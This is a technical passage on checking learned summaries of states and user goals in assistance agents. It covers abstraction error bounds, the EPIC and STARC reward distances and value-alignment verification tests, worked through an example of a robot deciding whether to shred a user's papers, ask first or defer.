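On average, the value of an action in the small MDP differs from its real value by at most

(L_R + γ · K · L_P) / (1 − γ)

where K is at most the size of the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. This has the same form as the bound for merged goals. But L_R and L_P are averages over the situations the agent visits, while ε and η were worst cases, so a designer can estimate them from a sample.

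The designer can estimate an upper limit on L_P by recording the probability that the model gave to each summary that actually came next, then subtracting the average of these probabilities from 1. About 33,400 independent samples are enough to estimate L_R and this upper limit to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, however many situations there are.

The upper limit also counts ordinary randomness as error. If a user picks a bowl or a mug by coin flip, a perfect model gives each a probability of one half, and the estimate is 0.5 even though L_P is zero. In five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole, most estimates were between 0.2 and 0.6. At γ = 0.9, with rewards between −½ and ½, K can be as large as 5. An L_P of 0.2 then gives a bound of 9, when the values span only 10. The agents performed about as well as the ones they were copied from, but the bound is too loose to show this.

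*Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, uses a similar check on an agent that crosses a building while avoiding moving adversaries. The agent learned to leave a room in each of four directions, with estimates of L_P from 0.48 to 0.78. The paper calls its bounds "quite conservative", but a direct comparison of values was not reassuring either. In a nine-room building where the agent had three lives, the learned model predicted a discounted value of 0.43, while the average in the full simulation was 0.01. The paper describes such results as consistent because the prediction lies between the measured discounted value and the measured undiscounted value of 0.70.

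A summary with a low average error can also have a large error in a rare situation. Suppose two situations share a summary, and the agent spends a fraction p₁ of its time in one and p₂ in the other. Their values can differ by at most the average bound multiplied by 1/p₁ + 1/p₂. If the agent spends one step in 1,000 in each situation, the multiplier is 2,000.

The samples may also not be independent. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) showed in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* that when an agent sees only summaries, what follows one visit to a summary can depend on what followed earlier visits. They restored the guarantees with statistical bounds that allow each sample to depend on earlier ones. But their proof assumes that merged states have similar rewards and transitions, so a designer cannot use it to show that they do.

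The steps in an assistant's session are highly dependent on each other because the user's goal stays the same throughout. A designer who records 33,400 steps in sessions of 100 steps has seen only 334 goals.

### When the assistant changes its behaviour

A summary's measured errors under one policy may poorly predict its errors under another. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) show this in *Deep SPI* with a two-corridor maze. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns 1. Moving up earns a large reward in the first corridor and a much larger penalty in the second, which the agent rarely enters. As long as the agent always moves right, the two end cells have the same value, so a summary that merges them looks accurate. If the agent then discovers the reward for moving up, it will also move up in the second corridor.

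The PPO algorithm merged the two cells and learned to always move right, which gave a return of about 4.8. The paper's own algorithm trains the summary to predict rewards and transitions, and limits how far each update can change the policy. It kept the cells separate and got a return of about 8.

The theory behind it measures a change of policy by D, the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action in any situation. If N is the average number of steps in an episode, the predicted and real returns of the new policy differ by at most

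N · (L_R/γ + K · L_P) / (1/D − γ)

with both errors measured under the old policy. Take γ = 0.9, ten-step episodes, L_R = 0.01 and L_P = 0. The bound is 1.1 if the policy stays the same, 2.1 if D is 1.05 and 12 if D is 1.1. It becomes infinite at D = 1/γ, or about 1.11. At γ = 0.99 the limit on D is about 1.01.

An assistant that has always kept old papers and now begins to shred them has made a large change to its policy. Its good record from keeping papers is no evidence that its summary separates users who would mind the shredding from those who wouldn't. The designer has to measure the summary's errors again after each small policy change, or collect test data in a simulation where the assistant tries every action.

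### Checking a learned belief

These results assume that the agent sees the state, but an assistant's summary represents a belief about a goal the assistant cannot see. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to POMDPs, which include assistance games with a fixed human policy. The agent first learns a small model of the environment. A second network is then trained to update a summary of the belief after each action and observation, so that its output approximates what Bayes' rule would give in the small model.

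The bound on the average error in the agent's values adds up three kinds of error:

- the small model's errors about rewards, transitions and observations
- the distance between the learned belief and the one given by Bayes' rule
- the difference in rewards and transitions between the true state and a state drawn at random from the learned belief.

The last of these makes the bound a poor test of an assistant that is rightly unsure. Suppose the assistant correctly gives two goals equal probability, and its action earns 1 under one and 0 under the other. A goal drawn from its belief is the wrong one half the time, so the average difference in reward is 0.5. If this continues at every step, it adds 5 to the bound at γ = 0.9, when the assistant can earn at most 10. The bound can approach zero only if the assistant works out everything about the goal that affects rewards or behaviour. (This follows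 from the definition of the term.)

The method also requires access to the true state during training, so an assistant would have to be trained with simulated users or people who reveal their goals. In practice, Avalos and colleagues train with a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which supports the guarantee only as it approaches zero.

The learned belief worked well in small tests. In a card game, the agent had to name the suit of a card it had seen eight steps earlier, and only this method learned to do it. The method also scored highest in a version of Space Invaders that hid which way the aliens were moving. These results show that the network can remember useful evidence, but not that the bound is tight enough to certify the learned belief.

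### Comparing the goals in a class

If the designer can write down the reward functions that share a summary, they can also check the summary by measuring how different those functions are. Simply subtracting one from the other can make equivalent reward functions look very different, because they may differ by potential shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces the EPIC distance, which first removes any shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards over randomly sampled situations, actions and next situations. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for reward functions that differ only in shaping and scale to 1 for exact opposites. The paper proves that if a robot follows the best policy for one reward function when the other is true, its loss shrinks to zero as the distance does.

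*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) objects that this guarantee depends on the overall size of the rewards, not on how much the choice of policy matters. For example, suppose two reward functions share a huge penalty for an impossible event, such as a bowl jumping onto a shelf by itself, but disagree about everything that can happen. EPIC samples impossible events along with possible ones, so the shared penalty makes the two functions look similar.

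A STARC distance takes the environment into account. One version replaces each reward with

E[ R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γ · V^π(S′) ]

where S′ is the next state and V^π is the value of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This removes shaping, and also any change that leaves the expected reward of each action the same. The designer then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between the two.

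Suppose a robot switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because reward function R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. Let J₁ be the value of a policy under the true reward function R₁. Skalse and colleagues proved that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. They also proved a lower limit of the same form, so a large distance means that some such switch does real harm. No EPIC distance gives an upper limit of this kind.

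Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions for small random MDPs, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for STARC. A better choice of norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. But distances estimated from samples can be far too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, two reward functions with a true distance of zero were estimated to be 0.90 apart, and exact opposites 1.71 apart. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly.

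STARC and EPIC both ignore the scale of rewards, so neither distance is safe for merging goals when the assistant is unsure which goal is true. Both give a distance of zero between the user who slightly prefers to keep the old papers and the user who needs them, because with only two options their rewards differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor.

The designer can avoid this by leaving out the division by size. For a goal θ and the goal θ′ that represents its class, let

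Δ(θ) = max_π J(π; R_θ − R_θ′) − min_π J(π; R_θ − R_θ′)

Computing Δ(θ) takes two runs of an ordinary planning algorithm, one that maximises the difference between the rewards of θ and its representative θ′ and one that minimises it. If users in each class behave alike, planning with the representatives loses at most Σ_θ b(θ) · Δ(θ), because replacing θ with θ′ changes the gap in value between any two policies by at most Δ(θ). For the two users with papers, who value shredding at 0.9 and −100, Δ is 100.9. If users in a class behave differently, the designer must also compare their human policies, which no distance between rewards can do.

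### Questioning the assistant

A designer who cannot read the assistant's reward function can test it with questions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test. They call a robot aligned with a user if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the user's. They assume the robot acts optimally under its own reward function, which is a weighted sum of features known to both the robot and the user.

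For each state s, take an action a that is best for the user and an action b that isn't. Let Φ(s, a) be the total discounted features that result from taking a and then following the user's best policy. A robot with weights w′ is certain to be aligned if

w′ · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

for every such s, a and b. Most of these inequalities follow from a few of the others, so the designer can drop them and turn the rest into questions.

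In one gridworld, a robot gets 50 points for reaching a green square and loses 1 point on each white square and 50 on each blue water square. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. The first is whether it prefers going straight to the green square over crossing more white squares, and the second is whether it prefers white squares to water.

Watching the robot act in chosen states cannot give the same certainty, because a robot that acts partly at random may act differently next time. Brown and colleagues also proved that a tester can use two specially built environments to verify a robot, to within any chosen error, for every environment with the same states and rewards. But the tester must see the robot's entire policy in both.

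In a driving simulation, the tester first had to learn the user's preferences from comparisons. With simulated users, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

The test covers only what a robot does when it knows the goal. In the office-supplies game, a robot that believes θ is 1.0 passes the test for a user with θ = 0.6, although it overestimates how much the paperclips matter.

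The designer can test whether the summary preserves the stakes by asking the robot what to do when the user's goal is uncertain. If the user is equally likely to want a clear desk or to slightly prefer keeping the papers, the robot should shred them. If the second possibility is instead that the user needs the papers, the robot should keep them. A robot that has merged the two goals that favour keeping the papers gives the same answer in both cases. Brown and colleagues did not study such questions, but each answer still gives a linear inequality, now in the robot's rewards for each pair of goal and outcome.

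### Searching for the worst mistake

When there are only a few possible goals, the designer can compare the summary with the full belief in every case. Suppose the users of the shredding robot have five possible goals. Before the robot acts, it sees whether the user tidies the desk.

| Goal | Share of users | Keep | Shred | Chance of tidying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers to keep the papers | 30% | 1 | 0.9 | 30% |
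| Prefers to keep them | 9% | 1 | 0.8 | 30% |
| Needs them | 1% | 1 | −100 | 30% |
| Wants a clear desk | 40% | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Would quite like a clear desk | 20% | 0.5 | 1 | 80% |

The robot may also ask the user what to do, at a penalty of 0.1, and then do as told. The learned summary has two classes, "keep" and "shred", and gives each class the rewards of its commonest goal. The designer can check and repair it as follows:

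1. For each thing the robot might see, calculate the full belief by Bayes' rule and the expected reward of every option.
2. Find the option that the robot would choose from its summary, and calculate what it gives up under the full belief.
3. If the robot gives up too much, compare the goals within each class. Look for different best actions, different margins and different decisions about when to defer. Give more weight to likelier goals.
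4. Split off the goal that contributes most to the difference, and return to the first step.
5. Once the choices are good enough, vary the penalty for asking and the user's reliability. Compare the points at which the robot stops asking or starts deferring with those for the full belief.
6. Repeat everything with other plausible priors and human policies.

With two classes, the robot values shredding at 0.98 if the user tidies and 0.93 if not, so it never asks. It actually earns −0.06 on average, while asking would earn 0.90. Comparing best actions does not reveal this problem, because the goals within each class have the same best actions. Multiplying each goal's share by Δ gives 1.01 for the user who needs the papers, 0.10 for the one who would quite like a clear desk and 0.01 for the one who prefers to keep them. The loss can be at most the sum of these, 1.12, which is close to the actual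 loss of 0.96.

After the designer splits off the user who needs the papers, the robot asks in both cases, as it should. (Storing each class's average rewards, weighted by the prior, would also have worked here, but only because users within a class behave alike.)

The fifth step still finds a difference. To test deferral, let the robot propose shredding and leave the papers alone if the user objects.

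| | Full belief | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks up to this penalty, if the user tidied | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Asks up to this penalty, if not | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Defers to a user who is right more often than this, if the user tidied | 56% | 98% | 60% |

If the penalty for asking were 0.28, the robot with three classes would sometimes ask when it should keep the papers. Putting the user who would quite like a clear desk in a separate class corrects this and lowers the threshold for deferring to 56%. The designer now has four classes for five goals, but would have stopped at three after testing only the robot's choices at the original penalty.

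The procedure always ends, because in the worst case every goal gets its own class. With thousands of goals, the designer may be unable to calculate the full belief for every history, but can still search for pairs of goals with a large Δ, or for evidence that leads to a bad choice when the summary is used. Any failure found this way is real within the model, but failures may still exist if the search finds none.

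### How much a clean record proves

Testing a learned summary on random goals can put an upper bound on how often it fails. If a fraction p of goals lead to failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. For n = 3,000 and p = 0.001, this is about 5%. A designer who sees no failures in 3,000 random goals can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 goal in 1,000 leads to failure. But if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, 3,000 tests will find no failures about 74% of the time.

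Whether this is good enough depends on how bad a failure is. If a plan normally has a value of 1 and a failure loses 2,000, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 loses an average of 2 per user, twice the plan's normal value. To show that failures lose less than 0.01 per user on average, the designer would need about 600,000 tests without a failure.

Small tests can favour the dangerous assistant. Among users who don't need their papers, the two-class robot that never asks scores 0.95 on average, while a robot that asks scores 0.90. If a designer tries both on 100 random users, there is a 37% chance that none of them needs their papers, in which case the designer will probably choose the wrong robot.

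The designer can do much better by choosing which goals to test according to their stakes. Suppose severe harm is possible under only one goal in 1,000, and the designer can list those goals. If 3,000 tests drawn from that list produce no failures, the designer can conclude that severe failures affect fewer than about one user in a million. If each failure causes a loss of 2,000, the expected loss is less than about 0.002 per user. This conclusion depends on the list being complete.

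The designer also needs to test the assistant on new goals after every repair, because an assistant adjusted until it passes 3,000 particular tests will pass them again, whatever its failure rate on other goals.

### The tester's model of the user

Nearly all these checks depend on assumptions about how people behave. The designer needs a human policy to calculate the full belief, to simulate users and to predict who will object to a bad plan. If the assistant learned from the same human policy, the check can repeat the assistant's mistake and so fail to detect it.

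In the shredding example, suppose the user has tidied the desk and judges correctly 95% of the time. Under the designer's model, proposing to shred and waiting for an objection is worth 0.61 more than leaving the papers alone. But if the users who need their papers are always out of the room, and the robot treats silence as consent, waiting is worth only 0.13 more than leaving the papers alone, and slightly less than shredding at once. In that case, a robot that defers in every simulated test would still destroy papers that someone needs.

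Trying several human policies helps if one of them includes the mistake, and here the designer would have to think of users who leave the room. Records of real people can reveal behaviour that nobody thought of, although they show only how people behaved with the old assistant. The records should cover several actions by each user, because the faulty merger in the five-goal table predicted each signal correctly when taken alone.

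Tests with real people avoid some of these assumptions, and the results can be much worse than in simulation, as the 72% accuracy in Brown and colleagues' pilot suggests. Such tests are also slow, so they rarely include enough users for an unusual goal to come up by chance. A designer can instead give participants goals to act out, including rare ones with high stakes, but people acting out a goal may behave differently from people who have it. For example, someone pretending to need the papers on their desk may object sooner than someone who needs them but has forgotten they are there.
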